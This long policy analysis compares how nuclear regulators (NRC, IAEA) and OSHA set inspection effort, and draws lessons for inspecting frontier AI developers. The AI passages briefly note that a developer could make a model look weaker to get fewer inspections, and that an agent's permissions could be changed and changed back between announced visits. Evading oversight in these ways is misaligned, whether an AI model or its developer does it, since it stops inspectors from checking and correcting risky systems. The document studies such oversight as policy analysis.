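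In 1997, when inspectors' tours were limited to five years, the NRC (1997) wrote that the limit "appears to have contributed to maintaining objectivity". The limit later rose to seven years, and in September 2025 the commissioners raised it to ten because the agency kept struggling to fill the posts (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). They also opened the job to people with a background in the physical sciences as well as engineers. They asked staff to check later whether the changes had helped recruitment and retention, but not whether longer tours had affected inspectors' objectivity, the reason for the limit.

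Longer tours let inspectors get to know a plant well enough to spot what has changed, and the NRC normally keeps residents in place for at least four years for similar reasons. Other rules can partly make up for less frequent rotation. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) requires residents at certain nuclear fuel facilities to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, which takes little time and gives them something to compare their own site with.

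### A resident's week

Resident inspectors spend much of their week keeping up with the plant. They tour it, read control-room logs, and find out which equipment has problems and what maintenance is coming up. The NRC doesn't count this as direct inspection, but residents use it to choose what to inspect. A good choice often depends on what is happening that week. If one safety system is out for repair, for example, they may inspect the one the plant is relying on in the meantime.

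Resident inspectors work through the NRC's procedures, which include checking that valves and pumps are set up correctly and that fire protection works. Specialists from the regional offices do most of the detailed inspections of security, radiation and emergency planning. The residents brief them on arrival and join the closing meeting if they expect significant findings. If something goes wrong at the plant, the residents usually make the first assessment.

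Inspectors have to do some of this work at night, at weekends or on holidays. Each site should get at least 50 hours of it a year, on days the company can't predict.

### The baseline inspection

The baseline covers seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones of safety. They include preventing events that could upset the reactor, protecting workers from radiation, and security. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) lists the procedures for each and how often inspectors must do them. For example, equipment checks happen every quarter, emergency exercises every two years, and most radiation inspections every three years.

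Inspectors complete a procedure when they have examined a minimum number of samples, such as pumps or maintenance jobs, however many hours this takes. They choose the samples by risk instead of at random. Managers may move effort between procedures within a cornerstone, such as security, but not from one cornerstone to another, so a region with many security experts can't neglect radiation inspections to do more security inspections. The EU's AI Office, whose technical staff are strongest in cybersecurity, has no published rule of this kind.

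The manual also lets a region miss up to three inspection procedures a year across all its plants, but no more than one at any plant. The region must schedule the missed work for the first three months of the next year. It can postpone work only at plants with good records, and can never postpone an inspection that has to take place while a reactor is shut down for refuelling. One acceptable reason for postponing work is that a badly performing plant unexpectedly needed the inspectors.

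The table shows the planned hours of direct inspection each year at a typical two-reactor site. The figures come from *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), in which the agency's staff proposed the latest cuts.

| Area | Before the cuts | Staff proposal, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
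| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Checks on indicators, events and the company's own problem-solving | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026 with two main changes to the hours, as Herrera recorded in *Staff Requirements* (2026). They moved a 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years, which removes about 117 hours a year. They also kept a team inspection, listed at 35 hours a year in NRC slides, that the staff wanted to drop. With these changes, the plan cuts the total by about 42%, to roughly 1,160 hours. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) still gives the staff's figure of 38%.

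Direct hours understate the staff needed, because they leave out preparation, report writing and the residents' daily rounds. The Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered* reports that Calvert Cliffs, a Maryland plant with two reactors, had roughly 4,500 hours of NRC inspection activity in 2018. This is more than twice the baseline in the table, although some of those hours may have been for extra inspections.

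### Moving across the Action Matrix

The NRC grades each inspection finding by colour. Green means very low safety significance and white means low, while yellow and red are more serious. It also grades performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, which the companies report themselves. The NRC combines these grades in a table called the Action Matrix and places each plant in a column. Plants in the first column get only baseline inspections. Plants in later columns also get supplemental inspections, and the last column is for unacceptable performance.

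Suppose a plant in the first column is due 1,160 hours of inspection this year. Inspectors discover that poor maintenance would have stopped a backup generator from starting, and the NRC rates the finding white. The plant moves to the second column, and inspectors carry out a supplemental inspection to look for the cause and check that the company has dealt with it. If this takes two inspectors a week, or 80 hours, the plant's total rises by about 7% to 1,240. If more serious findings later moved the plant several columns along, and ten inspectors spent three weeks there, their work would add another 1,200 hours and roughly double the total.

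The durations in this example are invented, but the order of events follows the manual. The plant gets its full baseline inspection throughout, and the region can no longer postpone any of it. Supplemental work requires extra inspectors, so under the manual regional managers should keep enough staff for it, though only "within budget limitations".

Staff use a separate scale for accidents and near misses, because waiting for a grade would take too long. They estimate how likely the event was to damage the reactor core, then use that estimate and a set of fixed criteria to decide whether to leave the matter to the resident inspectors or send a larger team. The decision doesn't depend on whether the company was at fault.

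### Warnings from workers

The NRC handles workers' safety allegations through a separate system, with a coordinator in each region. Before a specialist visits a plant, she has to read every open allegation about the areas she will inspect. If she finds a similar problem, she contacts the coordinator to decide whether it needs further inspection. She leaves her review of the allegations out of her report, presumably to protect the people who made them. The NRC added the reading requirement in 2008, after studying how it had handled the case of inattentive security officers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

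The baseline inspection programme includes no hours for allegations, and reading them counts as preparation, so reading them doesn't reduce direct inspection. Following one up at the plant, however, may require a security or radiation specialist who is due to do a baseline inspection elsewhere. Accounting for the two kinds of work separately doesn't free up the specialist, but the limit of three missed procedures means that a region can't keep putting off baseline work to investigate allegations.

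### The industry pays

Federal law requires the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, through hourly charges for work on a particular plant and annual fees for much of the rest. Under the manual, a headquarters expert who gives an inspector a few hours of advice charges the time to a general oversight account. Beyond 16 hours, the NRC bills the plant for the time.

Paying for the NRC gives individual companies little power to make it serve their interests, because they have to pay, they can't choose their inspectors, and Congress sets the NRC's budget. When an NRC inspector reports a serious problem, the company's bill goes up, whereas an auditor in Gujarat under the old system could lose a client by reporting the truth.

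This does give the whole industry a reason to want fewer inspection hours. In 2019 its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, urged the NRC to cut baseline hours by 20%, and by at least 25% for better plants, according to RadWaste Monitor. The 2026 cuts went much further, and King lists lower costs for the companies among their advantages. But the industry would probably lobby for cuts even if taxpayers paid, because inspections also take up its employees' time. The direct savings are small. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, put the savings in oversight at about 40 posts and $9 million (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*), or about $95,000 per reactor.

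Politicians can also use fees to put pressure on a regulator. In Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, President Trump blamed hourly charges to applicants for holding back nuclear power, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*. The order set deadlines for licensing decisions and enforced them by limiting the fees the NRC can recover, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). These limits apply to licensing, but a similar limit on inspection fees would give a regulator an incentive to finish inspections early.

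### The case for cutting inspections

Congress and the president both pushed for the cuts. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and the executive order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 the agency began inspecting the minimum number of samples instead of an average number. The larger changes took effect a year later.

The staff argued mainly that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the programme's first five years, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. The average yearly number of findings worse than green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told colleagues that the inspections of security, radiation and emergency planning "don't yield a lot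 of findings" because the companies run these programmes well (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, 2026).

The figures on shutdowns and near misses are good evidence because, unlike the number of findings, they don't depend on how hard inspectors look. King's paper attributes the 2020 low in green findings to the pandemic's effect on inspections. More importantly, plants improved while the NRC was inspecting them for 2,000 hours a year or more, so the trend can't show that they will stay as safe with 1,160.

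### The case against

In *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell voted for the plan but criticised much of the reasoning. The staff had compared 2,012 hours now with 2,165 in 2000, as if the total had barely changed. Crowell pointed out that it peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The baseline has fallen by about half from that peak.

Crowell also objected to judging an inspection by its findings. The staff wanted to abolish the team inspection of how companies find and fix their own problems, because it had produced no finding worse than green in ten years. He replied that its purpose was to check whether the company's system worked, so that small faults didn't become large ones. The commissioners kept the inspection, to be done every three years by a smaller team. Crowell was less successful in opposing any move away from annual engineering inspections without a thorough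 review.

The NRC also raised the threshold for writing up a problem, so inspectors will now document one only if it had some actual effect, for example on a safety system. Companies must still fix the rest, but many will appear only in the companies' own records. The number of published findings will therefore probably fall even if plants get no safer, and the agency will have to be careful not to treat the fall as a reason for further cuts.

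The security changes drew the sharpest criticism. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required mock assaults on nuclear plants to test their guards. By 2028 the NRC will stop leading these exercises and will observe the companies running them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) links the change to growing interference by the Trump administration. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that self-inspection at Fukushima had overlooked safety problems before the 2011 disaster. One NRC employee said inspectors had found significant problems that the plants missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident but thought inspectors would overlook more.

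### Residents as the reserve

The cuts leave the resident inspectors in place and also make them the agency's reserve for urgent work. Their baseline work falls by 232 hours a year at each site. King expects them to spend 100 to 140 of those hours helping with inspections that regional specialists used to do. That leaves about 90 to 130 hours for urgent work, or two to three weeks of one person's time.

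This may not be a net increase in inspectors, because the regional offices that used to supply the extra ones are likely to shrink. Residents are also mostly generalists. They can cover for an absent colleague or help investigate an equipment failure, but would be less useful if the NRC suddenly needed three radiation specialists. The commissioners ordered more training for them, but Crowell warned that a short course can't easily replace specialist experience.

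The agency is losing that experience anyway. In 16 months it lost 510 employees and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, and the White House has proposed cutting another 196 posts. The commissioners also want regional inspectors to learn licensing work as the agency shifts its focus to new reactors. Crowell noted that investigators partly blamed the Three Mile Island accident on the NRC being too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the ones already running. The staff plan to finish a review of the cuts by December 2028, and the commissioners say they can restore inspections if safety declines significantly.

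### Where AI developers differ

A frontier developer has no single place where a resident could watch the dangerous work. Its researchers may work in one city while their models train in data centres in other states and its AI agents run on rented computers elsewhere. A resident would still learn a lot from being in the office, but would depend mostly on access to logs, code and internal messages, which OpenAI's embedded evaluators reportedly can't read. The NRC's three-day rule would then have to cover a resident's loss of access as well as a resident's absence.

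Nuclear plants also change slowly. The average American plant is about 42 years old, and when NRC staff reviewed the seven cornerstones after 25 years, they concluded that all were still valid. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Astra within about five months of each other. An inspection every three years would miss whole generations of models, and an AI body would have to rewrite its procedures far more often than the NRC does. Its inspectors might also be more likely to leave for a job at the developer than to stay ten years and become too friendly with it.

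The hardest difference to overcome is probably that AI has no agreed way to measure safety. An unplanned reactor shutdown means much the same at every plant, and engineers can estimate how close an event came to damaging the core. Nobody can yet calculate how much a jailbreak raises the chance of a catastrophe, and a developer that reports many incidents may just be better at noticing them. An AI inspectorate could still copy the minimum number of resident inspectors, the ban on moving effort between kinds of risk and the limit on postponed inspections, since none of these requires a safety score. It would have much less basis for rewarding a good record with fewer inspections. The NRC had 25 years of comparable data when it made that change, and its commissioners still disagreed about what the data justified.

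## International nuclear safeguards and their formula for inspection days

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a formula to convert the amount of material at a plant into a maximum number of inspection days. The formula dates from the early 1970s and applies to countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The NRC instead builds up its inspection hours from a list of procedures. No AI inspection body has a formula similar to the IAEA's yet.

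### Thirty times the square root of E

The formula comes from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, which is the template for the agency's agreements with these countries. Under paragraph 79, "routine inspections shall not exceed one per year" at sites with very little material. Paragraph 80 sets the "maximum routine inspection effort" for sites with more material.

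| Type of site | Yearly ceiling on routine inspection | In inspector-days |
|---|---|---|
| Any site with E of 5 or less | One inspection | No figure |
| Reactor or sealed store | One-sixth of an inspector-year | 50 |
| Other plant with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, but the ceiling can't be lower than 1.5 inspector-years | 450 or more |
| Any other plant | One-third of an inspector-year, plus 0.4 × E inspector-days | 100 + 0.4E |

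E is the amount of nuclear material the plant holds or the amount that leaves it in a year at normal capacity, whichever is greater. An inspector-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the plant for up to eight hours, and an inspector-year is 300 inspector-days.

The unit of E is the effective kilogram, which gives more weight to material that is closer to weapons grade. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4% counts as 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms, while a tonne enriched to 90% counts as 810.

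A plant that handles 400 kilograms of plutonium has a ceiling of 30 times the square root of 400, which is 600 inspector-days, or two inspector-years. Quadrupling the plant's size would only double its ceiling, presumably because checking a larger stock doesn't take proportionally more work. A plant with 100 kilograms would get 300 days under the same formula, but the minimum raises its ceiling to 450. A factory that makes 250 tonnes of 4% fuel a year also has an E of 400, but the rule for other plants gives it a ceiling of 260 days.

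### Ceilings without a floor

These figures are upper limits that protect the inspected country. An early article in the IAEA's bulletin lists them with other protections, such as rules that inspectors normally visit only agreed points in a plant and that the agency asks only for the information it needs. Countries can also reject individual inspectors before the agency assigns them.

Paragraph 81 lists what determines the "actual number, intensity, duration, timing and mode" of inspections within the ceiling. The criteria include the form of the material, how well the country's own accounting works, whether that accounting is independent of the plant's operators, and how far the country depends on others for nuclear material. None of them sets a minimum number of days, so the agency could spend 600 days at the plutonium plant or 60 without breaching paragraph 80. An AI law that copied the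 formula would protect developers from too much inspection but would not prevent gaps in coverage.

The IAEA guards against neglect in a different way, by publishing each year what it could conclude about the countries it inspects. For 2025 it reached conclusions on 179 of 190 countries, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The other 11 have an outdated type of agreement, meant for countries with little nuclear material, that suspends most of the agency's right to inspect. An AI inspection body could publish a similar list of developers, including those it could not reach a conclusion about. This would cost little and would let outsiders see the gaps.

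An allowance of inspection days is useful only if inspectors can get in. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Iran was still barring inspectors in June from everywhere except the Bushehr power plant, and the agency couldn't reach a conclusion on material that included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If that uranium is enriched to 60%, the level widely reported, it amounts to about 158 effective kilograms. A single plant holding it would have a ceiling of 450 inspector-days a year, but the agency couldn't use any of them while Iran barred access.

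### How the detection goals set the timetable

The formula limits the total inspection days, but separate detection goals determine how often inspectors need to visit. The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the smallest amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for most plutonium and 10 tonnes for natural uranium.

The IAEA also aims to detect a loss of nuclear material in time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into weapon components. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the country already has the facilities, has tested the processes and has assembled the rest of the bomb.

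For plutonium in spent reactor fuel, the goal is detection within three months, so inspectors need to visit about four times a year. Suppose a country has 12 reactors and each visit takes two inspectors two days. Quarterly visits would use 192 inspector-days a year, less than a third of the 600 that the formula allows. If the agency has concluded that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it can accept a longer detection time. Extending the goal to a year would cut the work to 48 inspector-days.

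A body that inspects AI developers could adopt this reasoning more easily than the formula. It would estimate how long a developer, or someone who stole a model, would need to cause serious harm with it, and plan checks at least that often. For a finished model, the estimate could be a few days, and no team of inspectors could visit every developer that frequently. Inspectors would instead need continuous access to logs, or a system that alerted them to certain changes.

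### Random and short-notice visits

A small number of inspections achieves more when some are unannounced. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at the most sensitive plants and a week elsewhere. Paragraph 84 also lets it make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

Suppose a plant breaks the rules in four months of the year, and inspectors would notice only if they came during one of those months. A manager who knows the dates of their three visits can break the rules in other months and avoid detection. If the inspectors instead pick three different months at random, they have about a 75% chance of catching at least one violation (1 − 8/12 × 7/11 × 6/10). The example overstates the weakness of announced visits in real nuclear work, where inspectors can use seals and material accounts to find out what happened while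 they were away. It may be closer to the case of an AI developer that can change an agent's permissions and change them back.

Most countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which widens the agency's access. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 visits under these protocols among 3,011 field verifications that year. Inspectors can get in within 24 hours, and sometimes with as little as two hours' notice. Two hours' notice is useful mainly when an inspector is already nearby, so short-notice visits save inspection days only if the agency keeps inspectors free to travel.

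Cameras and sensors that send data to headquarters save only a few visits. The IAEA estimated that they saved about 277 inspector-days in 2010, which is small compared with the more than 14,000 calendar days a year it now spends in the field.

### From single plants to whole countries

Inspections of declared plants are a poor way to find undeclared ones. Discoveries of secret nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s led to the Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997. The protocol gave inspectors more places to visit and more information to analyse, but the agency got little extra money. In 1985 a group of its largest funders had called for its budget to grow only with inflation, and with a few exceptions budget growth has stayed close to that.

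The agency responded by planning inspections for each country as a whole. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current method. A team lists the routes by which the country could obtain weapons material, such as diverting it from a declared plant or building a secret one, and estimates how long each would take. It sorts the routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. Short routes and those involving the most sensitive material get higher detection goals. The team then chooses inspections and other checks to meet these goals, and looks for visits that can serve several goals at once.

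Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) credit the changes since 1991 with making safeguards much more effective and efficient. The lighter regime for trusted countries, called "integrated safeguards", is now common. It combines the available measures to reduce duplication. Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, counted 71 countries under this regime, out of the 75 where the IAEA had found no sign of undeclared activity.

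By mid-2025 the agency had applied its newest method to 45 countries. Almost all could expect the same number of field visits as before or fewer, and a few needed slightly more. The agency says this was consistent with the need to stay within its existing resources. The old effort may have been about right in total and only needed redirecting, or the agency may have chosen detection targets it could meet with those resources. An outsider can't easily tell which, because the targets follow internal instructions.

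The main objection to this approach is that it weakens equal treatment. The formula sets the same ceiling for any two plants of the same type with the same E, and anyone can check the arithmetic, whereas under a plan for a whole country identical plants may get different numbers of visits because officials think one country could build a bomb sooner. The FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, described "uniform and nondiscriminatory verification parameters" as the purpose of the IAEA's inspection criteria. The agency replies that it applies the same standards everywhere, and that differences in countries' technical abilities, agreements and past conclusions let it "differentiate between States without discrimination".

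The agency is right that visiting countries equally often when their risks differ would waste inspectors' time. But a country can't confirm that it was treated fairly under standards it hasn't seen. The agency also spent 2019 to 2023 on a project to make its plans more consistent, which suggests that they had varied more than they should. An AI inspectorate would probably face the same complaint sooner, since it would be comparing direct competitors, some of them foreign. Publishing the criteria for extra inspections would partly answer that complaint.

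### Staff, sites and money

The IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 sites in 2025. For 2024, the IAEA reported over 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites, and its figures for 2018 were similar. The number of verifications has therefore barely changed in seven years, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards has kept growing.

Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is less than five days per verification and about 11 per site. At the agreement's 300 days per inspector-year, it is about 47 inspector-years, although calendar days and inspector-days aren't quite the same. That figure understates the number of people needed, as the NRC's direct hours do. If each inspector spent 50 to 100 days a year in the field, the work would take between 140 and 280 inspectors. The whole agency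 has about 2,500 employees, including people who work on nuclear energy and safety, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

In 1993 the safeguards department had a budget of about $65 million and carried out 8,200 inspector-days, or roughly $8,000 per inspector-day in 1993 prices. Besides time in the field, that covered costs such as laboratories, equipment and analysis at headquarters.

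The IAEA says in a brochure that its safeguards funding "has not kept pace" with demand. It has little spare capacity for unexpected work. In 2021, pandemic quarantine added 2,136 days to inspectors' time in the field, over 14% of the total. When the agency took on extra checks under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it staffed them mostly by moving people from other safeguards work, and it did not permanently replace those people.

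### What could play the part of E for AI

AI has no equivalent of E, which works well because a kilogram of plutonium is the same everywhere, inspectors can weigh it themselves, and physics sets a rough minimum on how much a bomb needs.

Training compute is the easiest candidate to count. If E were measured in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, the square-root rule would give 95 inspector-days for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and 300 for one trained with 10²⁷. But unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which Epoch AI counts as one model, would have a similar E even if one were much more capable. Compute also doesn't measure how well a developer guards the model.

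A model's capability is closer to what inspectors care about, but they would have to do much of the testing before they knew how much testing the formula allowed. The result would also depend on the testers' skill, and a developer that wanted fewer inspections would have a reason to make its model look weaker. Tests go out of date too, as Britain's institute has found, so scores from different years might not be comparable.

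A measure of internal deployment, meaning how much a developer uses its own AI agents and what it lets them do, would capture risks that arise before release, like those behind the Hugging Face intrusion. An inspectorate could count the hours that agents run and give more weight to those with wider permissions, much as the effective kilogram gives more weight to enriched uranium. Nobody has a sound basis for setting the weights, though. A thousand agents confined to a sealed test environment may be safer than ten that can change the company's security settings. The figures would also come from the developer's own logs, whereas nuclear inspectors can independently measure the stocks that operators report.

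The rule for reactors avoids the problem by allowing each one 50 days, whatever its size. An AI inspectorate could also set the same number of days for every frontier developer and use compute only to decide which companies to cover, as the EU and New York already do in part. With about 13 developers to inspect rather than 1,400 sites, it could then adjust each developer's number by hand and publish its reasons. The number should be a minimum, because a small inspectorate is more likely to visit a developer too rarely than too often.

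## Workplace safety inspection and the evidence on targeting

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules. Together with its state partners, it has about one inspector for every 7,300 workplaces, so it can't promise each workplace a minimum number of inspection days. It handles urgent matters in a published order of priority, then targets its remaining visits at the workplaces where it expects the most danger. OSHA, California's safety agency and an Indian environmental regulator have also chosen some visits at random, which has let researchers measure what inspections achieve and how much their results depend on good targeting.

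### Seven thousand workplaces per inspector

Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* reports that the AFL-CIO, America's main trade union federation, counted 1,651 inspectors for 12 million workplaces in its 2026 report. Of these inspectors, 618 were federal and 1,033 were employed by states. Official inspector counts are somewhat higher. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* gives about 1,850 inspectors and more than 8 million worksites, but its inspection figures stop at fiscal 2024. A more recent official forecast, quoted in SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges*, was for about 1,720 inspectors in 2026.

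The number of federal inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to counts by the Labor Department's inspector general cited in Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). OSHA head David Keeling wants to start filling 180 vacant posts (Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026)). Filling all of them would bring the union's count of federal inspectors to just under 800.

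Federal inspectors carried out 34,696 inspections in fiscal 2024, or about 41 each if there were 846 inspectors all year. At that pace, an inspector with 7,300 workplaces would need almost 180 years to visit them all. The trade magazine ISHN reported that the administration's fiscal 2026 budget proposal planned for 24,929 inspections. That is 28% fewer than in 2024 and close to what 618 inspectors would complete at 41 each.

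### Who gets a visit first

OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* ranks matters in four levels. The table adds the time within which OSHA aims to start an inspection.

| Priority | Matter | Target for starting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imminent danger of death or serious harm | Same day, or the next day at the latest |
| 2 | A death, or an incident that puts three or more workers in hospital | Ideally within one working day |
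| 3 | Complaints from workers, and referrals from other agencies, the press or employers | Normally five working days for a formal complaint about a serious hazard |
| 4 | Planned inspections | The office's own schedule |

Employers must report a death within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. A report of a single amputation counts as a referral, so it ranks third in priority. OSHA aims to start any resulting inspection within five working days. Several of these targets apply only when resources permit. Follow-up visits, which check that an employer has fixed a problem, generally take priority over all planned inspections.

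OSHA has no authority to close a workplace, even in cases of imminent danger, its top inspection priority. If an employer refuses to remove the danger, the agency has to ask a federal court for an order. How quickly the danger is removed then depends on how soon the court acts as well as on whether an inspector is available.

Local managers may depart from the order of priority if they document a good reason. For example, they may commit a fixed percentage of their resources to "emphasis programs", which are planned campaigns against particular hazards.

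### A letter or call in place of a visit

OSHA avoids many site visits by asking employers to investigate incidents themselves. Until 2015, employers had to report only deaths and incidents that put at least three workers in hospital. OSHA then extended the requirement to every hospital admission, amputation and lost eye, and needed a way to sort the reports.

OSHA's *Revised Interim Enforcement Procedures for Reporting Requirements under 29 C.F.R. 1904.39* (2016) requires an inspection in some cases, including when a worker dies, two or more workers are hospitalised, an injured worker is under 18, or the employer has had similar incidents in the past year. In other cases, the area director considers factors such as whether other workers are still exposed to the hazard and whether anyone at the company has filed a whistleblower complaint. The director then either sends an inspector or opens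 a "rapid response investigation", which normally involves no visit. OSHA aims to phone the employer within a day. The employer has five working days to find the cause, correct it and send evidence, such as photographs or new work rules. If the employer does not respond adequately, OSHA may inspect.

OSHA sorts complaints in a similar way. It normally inspects after a current employee or a representative signs a written complaint that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a harmful violation. An unsigned complaint can also lead to an inspection, for example if it alleges a serious hazard or concerns an employer with a history of wilful or repeated violations. Otherwise the agency contacts the employer by phone, email or letter and asks for a reply within five working days. OSHA sends the reply to the worker who complained, who can dispute it and request an inspection.

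This procedure costs little, but it relies on the employer's honesty. The worker's right to dispute the employer's reply is a good safeguard in a factory, where the worker can see whether the guard is back on the machine. An employee who reports a weakness in an AI model may have no access to the fixed version, so an AI inspectorate would have to check more of the replies itself. It could still copy OSHA's published deadlines, which cover millions of workplaces. The EU's AI Office announced its complaint channels without setting deadlines.

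One OSHA region also reduces its load by using a free consultation service that doesn't issue penalties. In Nebraska, Missouri and Kansas, employers with 250 or fewer workers at the site can answer some injury reports by inviting in the service. The region tested this for two years and concluded from its own evaluation that it improved protection, according to OSHA's *Consultation Rapid Response Investigation (RRI) Transfer Program (CRT)* (2024). The consultants can ask to suspend transfers when they are short of staff, so the arrangement may be unavailable when OSHA needs it most.

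### How reactive work crowds out planned visits

About half of OSHA's federal inspections are planned. Bloomberg Law's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025) reports 17,170 planned inspections in fiscal 2024, up 8% from the year before. The other roughly 17,500 responded to complaints, accidents and other reports, or followed up earlier inspections.

Planned inspections are OSHA's lowest priority, so if it followed its priorities strictly, any cut would fall entirely on them. If OSHA carried out 24,929 inspections and its reactive work stayed at the 2024 level, only about 7,400 of them would be planned. A 28% cut in total inspections would therefore mean a 57% cut in planned ones. A sudden rise in complaints would also reduce planned inspections, even if OSHA lost no staff.

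This calculation illustrates a risk and doesn't describe what has happened since. *Workplace Inspections by OSHA Dropped Over a Six-Month Period of 2025* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) reports that inspections fell by 20% over six months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, but that figure combines planned and reactive visits. Managers can protect planned work by reserving a share of visits for emphasis programmes, or by answering more complaints with letters. The even split in 2024 suggests that they do some of this, although inspectors may just have had enough time left for planned visits after dealing with urgent matters that year.

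If no share of capacity is reserved for planned inspections, managers could easily overlook the ones that are missed, because nobody calls about them, whereas a worker whose complaint goes unanswered can call again. If hazards then go uncorrected and cause accidents, responding to those accidents will displace still more planned inspections.

### Points for harder inspections

OSHA used to measure its enforcement mainly by counting completed inspections. In a memo to its regional heads, OSHA (2019) admitted that the count "created an unintended incentive to complete less demanding inspections". The agency says it never set quotas, but an office that visited five small building sites still recorded more inspections than one that spent the same weeks at a chemical plant.

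In 2015 OSHA began to weight inspections differently, based largely on how long they took. A routine inspection earned one "enforcement unit" and the most complex earned up to eight, according to ISHN. OSHA revised the scale for fiscal 2020 to also reflect the danger involved and the agency's priorities.

| Units | Type of inspection |
|---|---|
| 7 | Criminal and other "significant" cases |
| 5 | Deaths and catastrophes; chemical plants and similar sites |
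| 3 | Planned inspections for leading causes of death, such as falls and electrical hazards |
| 2 | Planned inspections for other priorities, such as heat and combustible dust |
| 1 | All others |

The agency also planned to start counting rapid response investigations and complaints handled by phone, which take up staff time without producing an inspection.

Weights reduce the incentive to choose easy work but don't remove it. If inspecting a chemical plant takes ten times as long as a routine visit and earns five units instead of one, an office still earns twice as many units per hour from routine visits. The top weight, for criminal cases, also partly rewards results, because an inspection usually becomes a criminal case only after inspectors have found something serious. This could discourage visits to workplaces that are probably safe.

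An AI inspectorate that counted evaluations would have the same problem, because a quick test of a minor release would count as much as a month-long test of a developer's most dangerous model.

### What a random inspection prevents

Simply comparing inspected workplaces with others is a poor way to find out whether inspections work. Inspectors often arrive after an accident or a complaint, so they tend to visit more dangerous workplaces. Injuries there may also fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can be highly inaccurate even when researchers match similar workplaces or adjust for their differences.

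Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's safety agency had assigned at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but weren't selected. Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

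The random draw makes this strong evidence that inspections prevented injuries at the workplaces in the study. It is weaker evidence that they caused no job losses, because 409 pairs may be too few to reveal a small loss. The injury figures depend on what firms and workers report. An inspection might lead an employer to discourage claims, which would make the benefit look larger than it was, or to keep better records, which would make it look smaller. The comparison can't show whether fear of a visit makes firms more careful. Levine also told the committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, but this extends a result from one state's programme to the whole country.

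### Choosing workplaces by prediction

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal OSHA programme that targeted dangerous workplaces and assigned some of the inspections at random. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. This implies an average of about 27 serious injuries per workplace without an inspection, so these were clearly large or very dangerous sites. At small firms with one serious injury every five years, a 9% reduction would prevent about one injury for every 11 inspections.

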